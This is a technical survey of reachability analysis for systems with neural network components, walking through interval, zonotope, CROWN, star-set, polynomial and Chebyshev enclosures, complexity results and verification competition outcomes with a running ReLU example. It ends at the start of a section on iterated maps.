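# Reachability analysis of systems with neural network components: enclosing networks, iterated maps and flows

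## The problem: one network, an iterated map, or a flow

Reachability analysis, a technique from control theory and computer science, computes all the states a system can reach from a given set of starting states. Engineers use it to prove that a machine never enters a state they have marked as unsafe, for instance that a car never comes too close to the car in front. Althoff, Frehse and Girard (2021), in *Set Propagation Techniques for Reachability Analysis*, date the first tools for nontrivial continuous systems to the early 2000s. Researchers later applied the technique to systems containing neural networks, which mostly served as controllers.

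A neural network is a function built in layers. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, adds a constant, and applies a fixed nonlinear function called the activation. The most important activation here is ReLU(x) = max(x, 0); sigmoid and tanh are smooth alternatives. A ReLU network is piecewise linear, meaning that its input space divides into regions and, within each region, the network is a linear function plus a constant.

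A neural network controller takes the state of a physical system, called the plant, as input and outputs a command to the plant. In adaptive cruise control, the state might be the positions, speeds and accelerations of two cars, and the command might be an acceleration for the rear car. Controllers usually use sample-and-hold, which means that the controller reads the state once per control period and holds its output constant until the next reading, while the plant's state keeps changing.

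The reachable set is the set of all states the system can be in at a given time, or up to it, from a given set of initial states. If disturbances such as wind act on the plant, the set includes the states reachable under any admissible disturbance. Simulation, which follows one trajectory at a time, can prove a system unsafe by finding a trajectory that reaches an unsafe state. Even a thousand safe trajectories don't prove the system safe, because the initial set contains infinitely many points. For example, a network of three ReLU neurons can output 0 everywhere on [-1, 1] except on a stretch of width 0.000002, where the output rises to 1 and falls back. A thousand random trials have about a 0.1% chance of hitting this spike, and a million trials still miss it more than a third of the time.

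### Three choices of f

What replaces the single trajectory is the image of a set. For a function f and a set X, the image f(X) = {f(x) : x ∈ X} collects every value f takes on X. Systems with a network in them give three kinds of f:

- **One evaluation of the network.** X is a set of inputs, and f(X) is the set of all outputs the network can produce on them.
- **A map applied k times.** The map takes the state at one step to the state at the next, usually with a network evaluation inside it, and f is k copies of it in a row.
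- **The flow of a closed loop.** The plant obeys a differential equation with the network in its feedback, and f takes an initial state and a time to the solution at that time.

Goubault and Putot state this unification explicitly in *RINO*, a 2022 paper on a tool of the same name. Their method needs only enclosures of f and its derivatives over a set, whichever function f is.

The three cases can also be nested, as in a sample-and-hold control loop. The loop evaluates the network at the start of each control period and holds the command constant until the next, so the plant's flow over one period defines a map from state to state. Running the loop for k periods applies that map k times. A verification tool for such a loop therefore has to handle a network inside a flow inside an iteration, and can lose precision at each level.

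### What a computed set can prove

Tools can rarely compute f(X) exactly, so they compute an outer enclosure or an inner approximation. An outer enclosure certainly contains the true image or reachable set. If it misses the unsafe states, the system is safe. If it touches them, the result is inconclusive, because the overlap may lie outside the true set. An inner approximation contains only points that the system is certain to reach, so the system is unsafe if any of them is an unsafe state. If none is, the result is inconclusive.

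Goubault and Putot's results on Mountain Car, a standard test problem in which a car with a weak engine has to get out of a valley, show how the outer and inner approximations work together. After 75 steps of the discrete-time version, their outer enclosure of the car's position is roughly [-0.871, -0.683] and their inner approximation is [-0.825, -0.730]. If positions below -0.9 were unsafe at that step, the outer enclosure would prove safety. If positions below -0.8 were unsafe, the inner approximation would prove a violation. If the limit were -0.85, neither set would prove safety or a violation. The two sets also bound the conservatism, meaning how much larger the outer enclosure is than the true set. The outer interval is about twice as wide as the inner one, so it is at most about twice as wide as the true set.

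### Intervals, zonotopes and Taylor models

The simplest enclosure is an interval, given by its lowest and highest values. Interval arithmetic works on these endpoints. For example, [0, 1] + [2, 3] = [2, 4], and the rule for subtraction is [a, b] - [c, d] = [a - d, b - c]. ReLU never decreases, so it maps [-1, 2] to [0, 2]. A program that replaces every number in a formula with an interval and rounds outward computes an outer enclosure of the formula's range, with little more computation than evaluating the formula.

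The formula x - x on [0, 1] shows the weakness. The true answer is 0, but the subtraction rule gives [0, 1] - [0, 1] = [-1, 1] because it treats the two occurrences of x as if they varied independently. This is called dependency loss. Feedback loops are prone to it because the next state is the old state plus something the controller computed from the old state.

A zonotope avoids this loss because it represents where the uncertainty came from. It is a centre plus a sum of vectors, each scaled by its own symbol in [-1, 1]. In one dimension, x ∈ [0, 1] becomes x = 0.5 + 0.5ε₁, and x - x is exactly 0 because both copies contain the same ε₁. If y = 0.5 + 0.5ε₁ + 0.1ε₂, the pair (x, y) fills a thin parallelogram of area 0.2 along the diagonal, while the smallest box around it has area 1.2. The zonotope gives y - x = 0.1ε₂, which lies in [-0.1, 0.1], while the box gives only [-1.1, 1.1].

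Zonotopes are always convex, though, and nonlinear systems bend sets. A Taylor model can represent curved sets because it stores a polynomial in the initial state (and time, where time matters) plus an interval, called the remainder, that bounds the polynomial's error. For example, on [-0.5, 0.5], eˣ lies within 1 + x + x²/2 + [-0.035, 0.035]. *POLAR* (2021), a paper on verifying neural network controllers with Taylor models, gives the rules for computing with them. Adding two models means adding their polynomials and adding their remainders. Multiplying two means multiplying them out, dropping the terms above a chosen degree, and including a bound on the dropped terms in the new remainder.

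Taylor models reduce dependency loss but do not eliminate it. Subtracting the model of eˣ from itself cancels the polynomials but not the remainders, so the result is [-0.07, 0.07] instead of 0. Taylor models work well as long as the polynomial describes most of the set and the remainder stays small. However, the number of polynomial terms grows combinatorially with the number of variables and the degree (six variables at degree four already allow 210 terms). *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (2026) therefore restricts the polynomial to linear or nearly quadratic forms, so that the arrays have a fixed shape that suits graphics processors.

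Mixtures of these problems are common. In *Guaranteed approximations of arbitrarily quantified reachability problems*, Goubault and Putot (2023) consider a vehicle whose initial heading and turning rate each lie in [-0.01, 0.01]. They write its heading at time t as 0.01ε₁ + 0.01ε₂t, with ε₁ and ε₂ in [-1, 1]. This is a polynomial in time with zonotopes as coefficients, and at t = 0.5 it gives a heading in [-0.015, 0.015].

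### A running example

One system is small enough to follow by hand through all three cases. The network has one input, two ReLU neurons and one output:

N(x) = -2 ReLU(x) + 2 ReLU(-x).

For positive x only the first neuron is active, and for negative x only the second. In both cases N(x) = -2x. The network's output u sets the plant's velocity, dx/dt = u. The control period is 0.25 and the start set is [-1, 1].

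During the first period the command stays at N(x₀), so the state at time t is x₀ + tN(x₀). One full control period therefore takes x to exactly x + 0.25 N(x) = 0.5x. The true set after one period is [-0.5, 0.5], and each further period halves it. Because we know these sets exactly, any extra width in a computed set is error from the method.

### Why exact answers are out of reach in general

Computing the exact range of a function is a special case of computing an exact reachable set, and it is already intractable in general. For a single ReLU network, it is NP-complete to decide whether any input in a given polyhedron (a set described by finitely many linear inequalities) leads to an output in a second polyhedron. A "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check quickly, but no algorithm answers every instance in polynomial time unless P = NP.

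Katz and colleagues claimed the result in 2017, and Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, found gaps in the proof and repaired them. The original argument for the short proof was to guess an input and run the network on it, but it put no bound on how many digits the input's real-valued entries might need. Sälzer and Lange instead guess whether each ReLU is active or inactive. Once that pattern is fixed, the network is linear, and the remaining problem is a linear program, which can be solved in polynomial time. The difficulty is in choosing the pattern, since m ReLUs have up to 2ᵐ of them. If the number of ReLUs is bounded, the whole question can be answered in polynomial time.

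The hardness half of the proof encodes instances of 3SAT as networks. The task in 3SAT is to set true/false variables so that every clause of three literals contains at least one true literal. The expression 1 - ReLU(1 - x₁ - x₂ - x₃) computes a clause, since it equals 1 if at least one of the three bits is 1, and 0 if none is. A linear condition on the output can force the real inputs to be bits, because within [0, 1] the sum ReLU(½ - x) + ReLU(x - ½) equals ½ only at x = 0 and x = 1. Sälzer and Lange show that the question stays NP-hard even for networks with a single hidden layer and a single output.

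For networks with smooth activations such as sigmoid and tanh, it is not known whether an algorithm for exact verification exists. Isac, Zohar and colleagues (2023), in *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem*, showed that one exists if and only if there is an algorithm for deciding all statements about the real numbers with addition, multiplication and the exponential function. Tarski asked in the 1950s whether there is such an algorithm, and the known positive answer depends on an unproved conjecture in number theory. If one accepts a small error tolerance, reachability for these networks is again NP-complete.

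When a network runs in a loop with no limit on the number of steps, reachability is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can answer correctly in every case, however long it runs. Schilling and Zimmermann (2024) proved this in *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems*. The result holds even for a trivial plant that only takes the network's output as its new state.

They prove this by making the loop imitate a two-counter machine, a minimal computer with a numbered list of instructions and two counters that hold whole numbers. Each instruction adds 1 to a counter, subtracts 1 (leaving 0 at 0), jumps to another line if a counter is 0, or stops the machine. No algorithm can tell, for every such machine, whether it ever stops.

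The state of the loop is three numbers: the current line and the two counters. For each line, the network contains a small part that outputs a flag a, equal to 1 if the machine is on that line and 0 otherwise. In outline, the network adds 1 to a counter c by computing c + a, and subtracts 1 by computing ReLU(c - a), which cannot fall below 0. For a jump, it computes ReLU(a - c), which equals 1 exactly when the machine is on that line and the counter is 0, and shifts the line number accordingly.

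These parts run in parallel, and every part whose flag is 0 passes the state through unchanged. The network adds the results and subtracts the surplus copies, which leaves the machine's next state. Each pass through the loop simulates one step of the machine, so the loop reaches the line marked "stop" if and only if the machine stops.

A network with three inputs, three outputs and six hidden layers is enough, even with whole-number weights and a single starting state. One hidden layer is enough if the network can be wider. Schilling and Zimmermann call the value of their encoding mainly pedagogical, since Siegelmann and Sontag had proved a similar result for recurrent networks in 1991, but it does show that simplifying the plant does not make the general problem solvable. For piecewise linear plants, an algorithm can check one step, then two, then three, and will eventually find a violation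 if there is one, but no algorithm can always confirm that there is none.

A finite horizon removes this obstacle, at least for discrete steps. If the loop runs k times and the plant's step is piecewise linear, we can write the k passes as a single deeper network, so the problem is again NP-complete. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (Bournez, Cohen and Wurm, 2026) shows how the difficulty depends on the time limit for ReLU networks only four neurons wide. The problem is NP-complete if the limit is written in unary, as k marks, so that the input grows with the horizon. If the limit is written in binary, the problem is NEXP-complete, which is much harder, because a few dozen digits can specify billions of steps. With no limit, it is undecidable.

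Their construction stores a computer's tape in the digits of a real number and multiplies by 4 to move along it, so an error of size e grows to about 4ᵏe after k steps. They believe, but have not proved, that networks that never push two points further apart avoid the worst of this. The running example is one of these networks, since it halves distances.

Flows are less well understood. According to Bournez and colleagues, it is an open question whether a differential equation with a piecewise-linear right-hand side can simulate an arbitrary computer by its continuous motion. For systems that mix continuous motion with discrete switches, the exact question can be undecidable even over a bounded horizon. Gao, Kong and colleagues (2014), in *δ-Complete Analysis for Bounded Reachability of Hybrid Systems*, therefore relax the question slightly. Given a small tolerance δ, a time limit and a limit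 on the number of switches, an algorithm can always return either "safe", which is exact, or "δ-unsafe", which means that some perturbation of the system's equations of size at most δ would lead to a violation. A sample-and-hold loop fits this setting because a time limit also limits the number of control periods (the running example has four per unit of time).

A "δ-unsafe" result can be a false alarm. Gao and colleagues argue for treating the system as unsafe anyway, because no physical machine matches its equations to within an arbitrarily small δ.

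## Enclosing a single evaluation of a network

A layer with weight matrix W and constant vector b computes Wx + b from its input vector x (the affine part) and then applies the activation to each entry. To enclose the whole network, a tool carries out both steps on a set instead of a single vector, layer by layer. The methods differ in how they approximate the activation and in how much they record about dependencies between neurons' values.

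### Intervals

Suppose the inputs to a layer lie between the vectors l and u. A positive weight passes a low input on as a low output, and a negative weight reverses this. Write W⁺ for W with its negative entries set to 0, and W⁻ for W with its positive entries set to 0. The new bounds are then

l′ = W⁺l + W⁻u + b and u′ = W⁺u + W⁻l + b.

ReLU, sigmoid and tanh never decrease, so the activation simply maps the endpoints to the new endpoints.

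In the running example, the two hidden neurons receive x and -x. Both lie in [-1, 1], and ReLU maps each to [0, 1]. The output is -2[0, 1] + 2[0, 1] = [-2, 2], which is the exact range. The calculation allows both neurons to equal 1 together, which no input produces, but this does not widen the result because the extreme outputs come from the pairs (1, 0) and (0, 1), which do occur. If we change the first output weight from -2 to 2, the network computes 2|x|, whose range is [0, 2]. Intervals now give [0, 4], because the impossible pair (1, 1) produces the largest output.

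This dependency loss builds up with depth. For two layers with matrices W₁ and W₂ and no activations, the true half-widths of the outputs are |W₂W₁|r, where r is the vector of input half-widths and the bars take the absolute value of each entry. Interval propagation gives |W₂||W₁|r. When the weights have random signs, most of the terms inside W₂W₁ cancel, and the interval result is too wide by a factor of about √w, where w is the number of neurons per layer. With 100 neurons per layer, the excess grows roughly tenfold with each further layer.

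### Zonotopes

The affine part of a layer maps a zonotope to another zonotope without any error. If the original has centre c and its generators are the columns of G, the image has centre Wc + b and its generators are the columns of WG. The noise symbols stay the same, so terms that neurons share can still cancel.

The activation does need an approximation. For each neuron, the tool first bounds the incoming sum x by an interval [l, u]. If l ≥ 0, ReLU changes nothing, and if u ≤ 0, the output is 0. If l < 0 < u, ReLU lies between two parallel lines of slope λ = u/(u - l). The lower line, λx, touches ReLU at 0. The upper line, λ(x - l), meets it at both ends of the interval. The vertical gap between them is -ul/(u - l), so the tool replaces the neuron's output with

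λx + μ + με, where μ = -ul/(2(u - l))

and ε is a new symbol in [-1, 1]. Kochdumper, Schilling and colleagues (2022), in *Open- and Closed-Loop Neural Network Verification using Polynomial Zonotopes*, use this rule as the linear option in a more general method.

On [-1, 1] the slope is 0.5 and μ is 0.25, so ReLU(x) lies in 0.5x + [0, 0.5] and ReLU(-x) in -0.5x + [0, 0.5]. For the running example this gives

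N(x) ∈ -2x + [-1, 1].

The resulting range, [-3, 3], is looser than the interval result, [-2, 2]. But the zonotope preserves the fact that N falls as x rises, which the interval loses and which is needed to analyze a feedback loop. For the network that computes 2|x|, the terms in x cancel and the zonotope gives the exact range, [0, 2], while intervals gave a range twice as wide. Neither method is always tighter, so a tool can run both and keep the intersection.

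### Linear bounds carried backward

The two lines around ReLU don't have to be parallel. CROWN, a family of methods that computes linear lower and upper bounds, keeps the upper line λ(x - l) but allows αx as the lower line for any α between 0 and 1. It also works from the output back to the input. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, a tutorial on the verifier α,β-CROWN, explain the procedure. To find a lower bound on an output F = cᵀz, where z holds the outputs of the last hidden layer:

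1. Replace each entry of z by its lower line if its coefficient in c is positive, and by its upper line if the coefficient is negative (multiplying by a negative number turns an upper bound into a lower one).
2. The bound is now linear in the sums that enter this layer. Write those sums as Wz′ + b, where z′ holds the outputs of the layer before.
3. Repeat until the bound has the form F ≥ aᵀx + d, where x is the network's input.
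4. Minimise over the input box by setting each xᵢ to its lowest value if aᵢ is positive and to its highest value if aᵢ is negative.

The upper bound works the same way with the lines exchanged.

In the running example the output coefficients are -2 and 2. Step 1 takes the upper line for ReLU(x) and the lower line for ReLU(-x), which gives

N(x) ≥ -2 · 0.5(x + 1) + 2 · α(-x) = -(1 + 2α)x - 1.

With α = 0.5, this bound and its mirror image form the zonotope's strip, -2x + [-1, 1]. With α = 0, they form the strip -x + [-1, 1], whose range over [-1, 1] is exactly [-2, 2]. This range is tighter, though α = 0.5 gives the right slope. Every α in [0, 1] is sound, so a program can tune it freely, and α,β-CROWN tunes it for each neuron by gradient ascent.

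The lines depend on l and u, so the method must bound the input of every hidden neuron before it can bound the output. According to Li and colleagues, running the same backward pass for each hidden neuron, as if it were the output, gives the tightest bounds on these inputs. One pass takes about as long as computing a gradient, and graphics processors can run many at once.

### Star sets

The smallest convex region that contains the graph of ReLU on [l, u] is a triangle, bounded by y ≥ 0, y ≥ x and y ≤ λ(x - l). The zonotope's parallelogram has twice the triangle's area. A zonotope can't represent the triangle because its symbols vary freely in [-1, 1]. A star set has the same form as a zonotope, but its symbols must satisfy a list of linear inequalities, so it can represent the triangle by adding these three inequalities to the list for each ReLU.

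For the running example, the star set keeps N(x) within 1 - |x| of -2x. This error bound is 1 in the middle of the interval and 0 at the ends, so the star set has both the exact range [-2, 2] and the right slope. However, bounding a coordinate of a star set takes more computation than adding up absolute values, as we do for a zonotope. We have to solve one linear program for the minimum and another for the maximum, possibly for every neuron.

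### Enumerating the linear pieces

A tool can also compute the output set of a ReLU network exactly. At each neuron with l < 0 < u, it splits the set into the part where the neuron is active and the part where it is inactive, then propagates both parts.

A network with N ReLUs has 2ᴺ conceivable activation patterns but usually far fewer pieces, because many patterns impose contradictory conditions on the input. The running example has four conceivable patterns but only two pieces, [-1, 0], which maps to [0, 2], and [0, 1], which maps to [-2, 0]. Vincent and Schwager (2022), in *Reachable Polyhedral Marching (RPM)*, show a random network with two inputs and two hidden layers of 10 neurons that has 166 pieces, out of about a million conceivable patterns. They cite Nⁿ, where n is the number of inputs, as a better estimate of the number of pieces than 2ᴺ. A few hundred neurons can still produce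 100,000 to 1,000,000 pieces within one input set, and because the estimate grows exponentially with n, the method is practical mainly for networks with few inputs.

Most exact methods work layer by layer and give no usable result until they finish the last layer. Reachable Polyhedral Marching (RPM) instead starts in one polyhedron of the input space on which the network is affine, solves linear programs to find its faces, and crosses each face by switching the neurons that change state there. It finishes one polyhedron at a time and can stop as soon as it finds one containing an input that maps to an unsafe output. Vincent and Schwager applied it to a network-controlled aircraft taxiing on a runway, whose closed-loop dynamics have about 100,000 affine pieces.

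*Model-Agnostic Reachability Analysis on Deep Neural Networks* (Zhang, Ruan and colleagues, 2023) describes a method that ignores the network's layers and only queries it for outputs. If the output can't change faster than K times the change in input (K is a Lipschitz constant), each query rules out a cone of values around it, and further queries close the gap between the lowest value seen and the lowest value still possible. This works for any architecture, but several inputs require nested one-dimensional searches. In practice, the tool estimates K by multiplying the steepest slope between its queries by a safety factor. The result is weaker than a proof because this estimate can be too low, as it would be for a network like the three-neuron spike from the first section if no query hit the stretch where the slope is a million.

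### Sigmoid, tanh and quadratic approximations

Sigmoid and tanh have no linear pieces to enumerate, but linear relaxations still work. The zonotope version, as Kochdumper and colleagues give it, takes the smaller of the slopes at l and u. Since both curves are steepest at 0 and flatten out on either side, this is the smallest slope anywhere on [l, u]. If a is that slope and s is the activation, the difference s(x) - ax never decreases, so its extremes are at the endpoints. The relaxation is therefore

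ax + ½(s(u) + s(l) - a(u + l)) ± ½(s(u) - s(l) - a(u - l)).

CROWN-style bounds can use lines with different slopes above and below an activation function. If the function is concave over the input interval, the line through its endpoints is a lower bound and any tangent is an upper bound. If it is convex, the reverse holds. If the interval contains an inflection point, suitable tangents can provide both bounds.

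The quality of the enclosure depends heavily on the width of the input interval. On [-1, 1], the zonotope rule encloses tanh(x) in 0.42x ± 0.34, compared with ±0.76 for an interval enclosure. On [-4, 4], the slope drops to 0.0013 and the error rises to ±0.994, so the enclosure barely depends on x.

Kochdumper and colleagues reduce this error by approximating each activation with a quadratic polynomial and representing the sets as polynomial zonotopes, in which symbols can be multiplied as well as added. For each neuron, their algorithm computes the incoming sum as a polynomial in the symbols, bounds it by an interval, and fits a quadratic to the activation on that interval. It then applies the quadratic to the set and adds a bound on the fit's error as an extra uncertainty. Only the error bound has to be rigorous, so for sigmoid and tanh they fit the quadratic by least squares to 10 sample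 points. They bound the error by evaluating it on a fine grid and using known limits on the slopes to account for the points in between.

For ReLU there is also a closed formula, which on [-1, 1] gives the quadratic 0.25(x + 1)². ReLU lies below it by at most 0.25. In the running example the squares from the two neurons cancel, leaving

N(x) ∈ -2x + [-0.5, 0.5],

which halves the error of the linear relaxation.

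Kochdumper and colleagues compared the enclosures on random networks with two inputs, 50 hidden neurons and two outputs. The true images were visibly non-convex. Zonotopes and star sets covered them with convex shapes, while polynomial zonotopes followed their curved boundaries. Taylor models also followed the boundaries to some extent, but less closely. Kochdumper and colleagues attribute this to the growth of the interval remainder and to the Taylor expansion, which fitted the activations less well than regression did.

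### Why Taylor expansions fail on wide sets

*Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) proves that this weakness of Taylor expansions is fundamental for activations like sigmoid and tanh. Above a certain width, raising the degree makes the enclosure worse.

The sigmoid σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) is smooth on the whole real line, but in the complex plane it has poles, points where its denominator is 0 and the function is infinite, at x = ±iπ, ±3iπ and so on. A Taylor series converges only inside the largest disc around its centre that contains no pole. For a centre m on the real line, the nearest poles of the sigmoid are at distance d = √(m² + π²). If the interval extends farther than d from m, the terms of the series grow on the part outside the disc.

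Xie and Alanwar consider the Taylor series of the sigmoid at 0 on the interval [-4, 4], which extends beyond the series' radius of convergence, π ≈ 3.14. The coefficients shrink as the degree rises, but the terms of degree 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 have magnitudes 1.00, 1.33, 2.13, 3.45 and 5.60 at the edge of the interval. From degree 5 on, each is about (4/π)² ≈ 1.62 times the one before. At degree 10 the error is 3.46, although the sigmoid's values all lie between 0 and 1.

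A sharper sigmoid reduces the largest half-width that a Taylor expansion can cover. Controllers that blend two modes of operation often use σ(x/τ) as a soft switch, which becomes more abrupt as τ decreases. The nearest poles are at ±iπτ, so their distance from the expansion point m is √(m² + π²τ²), which limits the half-width. At the switching point, m = 0, halving τ halves this limit, and with τ = 0.25 it is about 0.79. The limit increases away from the switch, so the method is weakest where the controller changes its behaviour. For tanh(x/τ), the nearest poles are at ±iπτ/2, half as far from the switching point.

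These are the limits as the degree goes to infinity. For large N, the largest half-width at degree N with allowed error tol is close to d · tol^(1/N). For the ordinary sigmoid at m = 0 and an allowed error of one in a million, Xie and Alanwar could certify a half-width of only 1.42 at degree 16.

Chebyshev interpolation avoids the limit. The interpolant of degree N equals the function at N + 1 points spread over the whole interval, more densely towards its ends. Its error shrinks geometrically if the function has no pole inside some ellipse whose foci are the interval's endpoints. Such an ellipse can be as flat as necessary, so poles off the real line always leave room for one, whereas a disc that covers a wide interval must also be tall. For poles at height d above and below the centre of an interval of half-width w, the error falls roughly like ρ⁻ᴺ, where

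ρ = d/w + √(1 + d²/w²).

ρ is greater than 1 for every w, so some finite degree is enough for an interval of any width. Widening the interval brings ρ closer to 1, which requires a higher degree, roughly in proportion to w/d.

Xie and Alanwar measured the largest error of three kinds of polynomial approximation to the sigmoid on [-4, 4]. Bernstein polynomials, which *POLAR* uses for activations, improve very slowly but do not diverge.

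| Degree | Taylor | Bernstein | Chebyshev |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.82 | 0.092 | 0.031 |
| 8 | 2.1 | 0.059 | 0.0018 |
| 32 | 700 | 0.019 | 5.8 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| 64 | 1.6 million | 0.010 | 5.2 × 10⁻¹⁴ |

The cap applies specifically to Taylor expansions. The quadratics that Kochdumper and colleagues fit by regression also use the whole interval, so the cap does not apply to them either, but a quadratic can only roughly approximate a sigmoid over a wide interval.

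### What the change of polynomial gains in a network

The advantage of Chebyshev over Taylor polynomials is much smaller for whole networks than for single functions. Xie and Alanwar compared the two in a program that was otherwise unchanged, starting with random layers of 16 tanh neurons. When the incoming sums had a half-width of 0.5, the Taylor enclosure was 1.02 times as wide as the Chebyshev one. The ratio rose to 3.1 at half-width 2 and to 45.7 at half-width 6, but after two to four layers it settled at about 1.3.

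They then trained classifiers with tanh layers of 200 neurons to separate three interleaved spirals in the plane. For each point, they tried to prove that the label stays the same throughout a square of half-width ε around it. With six hidden layers and degree 4, the Taylor method left 35.9% of the plane unproved at ε = 0.12 and 58.0% at ε = 0.18. The Chebyshev method left 31.2% and 52.0% unproved, respectively.

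They also trained a six-layer network on MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images, and allowed the brightness of the whole image to change by up to 0.30 and its contrast by up to 30%. Interval propagation proved nothing for any of the 60 test digits, as expected at that depth. The Chebyshev method covered on average 1.12 times as much of the permitted change as the Taylor method. When only the contrast varied, the Chebyshev method proved the full range for 58 digits and the Taylor method for 52. These changes need only two symbols, whereas independent noise on each pixel would need 784, which the dense representation they used isn't designed to handle.

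One comparison used softmax, the function that turns a network's scores into probabilities. It measured how far three scores could vary while each method could still prove that the same score stays highest. The true limit was 0.750. Intervals reached 0.456, Chebyshev polynomials reached 0.614 at degree 1, and Taylor polynomials needed degree 8 to reach 0.612. Raising the degree further hardly helped either polynomial method, because other parts of the set representation then limited the result.

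In closed loops at degree 4, the Chebyshev method could typically start from sets 1.07 to 1.22 times as wide, and up to 1.67 times for one benchmark with a tanh controller. The set representation again offset most of the gain.

In several cases the choice makes little or no difference:

- **Polynomial functions.** Neither method approximates anything, and the results agree to the last bit.
- **Sine, cosine and the exponential.** They have no poles, and the Chebyshev method can cover intervals at most twice as wide.
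- **Small input sets.** Every neuron then works on a nearly straight part of its activation. On published closed-loop benchmarks with their original starting sets, the results agreed to eight digits.
- **ReLU networks.** ReLU has a corner instead of poles. On single ReLU layers, Chebyshev polynomials did slightly worse.

Many tools intersect each neuron's enclosure with its exact range, which can also hide the difference. When a Taylor polynomial for a sigmoid diverges, the enclosure falls back to an interval inside [0, 1], which looks reasonable but loses the dependencies between neurons. Xie and Alanwar switched this fallback off for their comparison of single networks, so the Taylor results look worse than they would in a tool that uses it.

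The measured gap also depends on how carefully each method bounds its errors, although the theorem about wide sets does not. In Xie and Alanwar's first runs, the Taylor method's error bounds were 9 to 30 times too large on sigmoid switches, and the gap on the spiral classifiers was 10 to 20 percentage points. After they corrected the bounds, the gap shrank to between 5 and 7 points.

### Accuracy against cost

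The methods compare as follows on the running example and in computational work. The work estimates are for a network with n inputs and L layers of w neurons, and they ignore constant factors.

| Method | Enclosure of N(x) on [-1, 1] | Range | Work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | [-2, 2] | [-2, 2] | Lw² + wn |
| Zonotope | -2x + [-1, 1] | [-3, 3] | L²w³ + Lw²n |
| Backward linear bounds, α = 0 | -x + [-1, 1] | [-2, 2] | L²w³ + Lw²n |
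| Star set | -2x ± (1 - \|x\|) | [-2, 2] | as for zonotopes, plus linear programs |
| Quadratic polynomial zonotope | -2x + [-0.5, 0.5] | [-2.5, 2.5] | depends on the number of terms kept |
| Exact enumeration | -2x | [-2, 2] | up to 2ᴸʷ pieces, often nearer (Lw)ⁿ |

Zonotopes require a lot of computation in deep networks because each ReLU that might be active or inactive adds a symbol, which every later layer must process. Backward bounds require about as much because they need a separate pass for each hidden neuron. For both methods, computation grows only linearly with the number of inputs, which is why they can handle images.

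Quadratic approximations double the degree of a polynomial zonotope at every layer, which would bring it to 64 after six layers, so the set needs regular simplification. Kochdumper and colleagues tested polynomial zonotopes on ACAS Xu, a set of 45 networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid collisions. Each network has five inputs and six hidden layers of 50 ReLU neurons. They used quadratic approximations in the first two layers and linear relaxations after that, and they also split the input set. With this combination they proved five selected properties in 0.16 to 0.43 seconds each. On the same five, the star-set tool nnenum took 0.05 to 0.41 seconds and α,β-CROWN took 0.35 to 1.37. The choice of set matters less on networks this small than on larger ones.

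### How large a network tools can handle

The main comparison of tools is the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP), which runs them on the same problems with hardware of equal cost. The latest edition with a published report is from 2025, and another was scheduled for July 2026 in Lisbon. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) covers seven tools and 25 sets of problems. α,β-CROWN came first, followed by NeuralSAT, which combines bounds with techniques from logic solvers, and PyRAT, which uses zonotopes. CORA, which also uses zonotopes, came fourth, and the star-set tools NNV and nnenum came fifth and sixth.

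The networks ranged from a few hundred parameters to the 138 million of VGG-16, an image classifier. Parameter count alone is a poor guide to difficulty, because the number of varying inputs and the width of their ranges matter at least as much. Some VGG-16 problems varied a single pixel, and others varied all 150,528 input values. Some image-generating networks had up to 68 million parameters but only five varying inputs. Image classifiers with 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters and 3,072 varying inputs are closer to the usual robustness test, which checks whether small changes to all pixels can change the label. The α,β-CROWN team proposed these problems after removing those that basic CROWN bounds could solve, and set a limit of 100 seconds for each.

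Transformers are harder to enclose because they multiply computed quantities together and use softmax. The vision transformers in the competition had only two or three layers and about 70,000 parameters. Each pixel could change by up to 1/255 of its range.

Verification of small networks has clearly improved. The first ACAS Xu proofs took between seconds and days, and some never finished, while the 2025 competition allowed 116 seconds per problem. For large networks, some entrants weaken the guarantee. NNV offers a statistical method that scales better, but its guarantee holds only with a certain probability. SobolBox, which came last, relies on sampling and can report that a property holds without having proved it.

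α,β-CROWN owes much of its reach to parallel hardware. When one pass of bounds is inconclusive, it divides the problem into smaller ones, and Li and colleagues report that it can process tens of thousands of them at once on a graphics processor.

### Rounding errors

The formulas above assume exact real arithmetic, but both the verifier and the network run in floating-point arithmetic, which rounds after every operation. The verifier's rounding can push a computed bound slightly inside the true range, so that the enclosure no longer contains the whole range. Separately, rounding in the deployed network makes it compute a slightly different function from the one in the proof.

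The second effect can be large in contrived cases. For example, a network that computes ReLU(x + 10⁸) - 10⁸ in exact arithmetic returns x for every x in [0.5, 1], so one can prove that its output is at least 0.5. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, the representable numbers around 10⁸ are 8 apart, so x + 10⁸ rounds to 10⁸ and the network returns 0.

A verifier can account for its own rounding errors by rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up. To cover the network's rounding errors as well, it has to add a bound on the error in each layer, which a zonotope can represent with an extra symbol. Among the seven tool descriptions that Kaulen and colleagues reproduce, only PyRAT's mentions floating-point soundness. α,β-CROWN runs in 32-bit or 64-bit arithmetic.

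A correct result in the competition earns 10 points and an incorrect one loses 150, but the checks for incorrect results are only partial. If a tool reports a counterexample, the organisers run the network on it themselves, because some tools' stated outputs differed from what the network computed. A wrong proof is harder to catch, since usually nobody knows the true answer. Two sets of problems address this. *SoundnessBench* contains only false properties, with counterexamples that standard searches are unlikely to find, so a tool that claims a proof probably has a bug. The other set encodes logic formulas whose answers the organisers already know.

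For ordinary networks, whether a proof remains valid despite rounding errors depends mostly on its margin. When a neuron adds 1,000 terms in 32-bit arithmetic, the worst-case error is about 0.00006 times the sum of their absolute values, and later layers can amplify it. A property proved with a margin of 0.1 will usually still hold after rounding, but one proved with a margin of 0.00001 may not.

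## Applying a map many times

In a discrete-time system, a map g takes the state x(k) after k steps to the next state, x(k+1) = g(x(k)). The map may be a neural network that models a physical system, or it may combine a network controller with a formula for the plant. In the running example, the formula g(x) = x + 0.25 N(x) is exact. For most plants, a discrete formula only approximates the continuous motion, so a proof about the formula does not necessarily hold for the plant itself.

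### One step at a time

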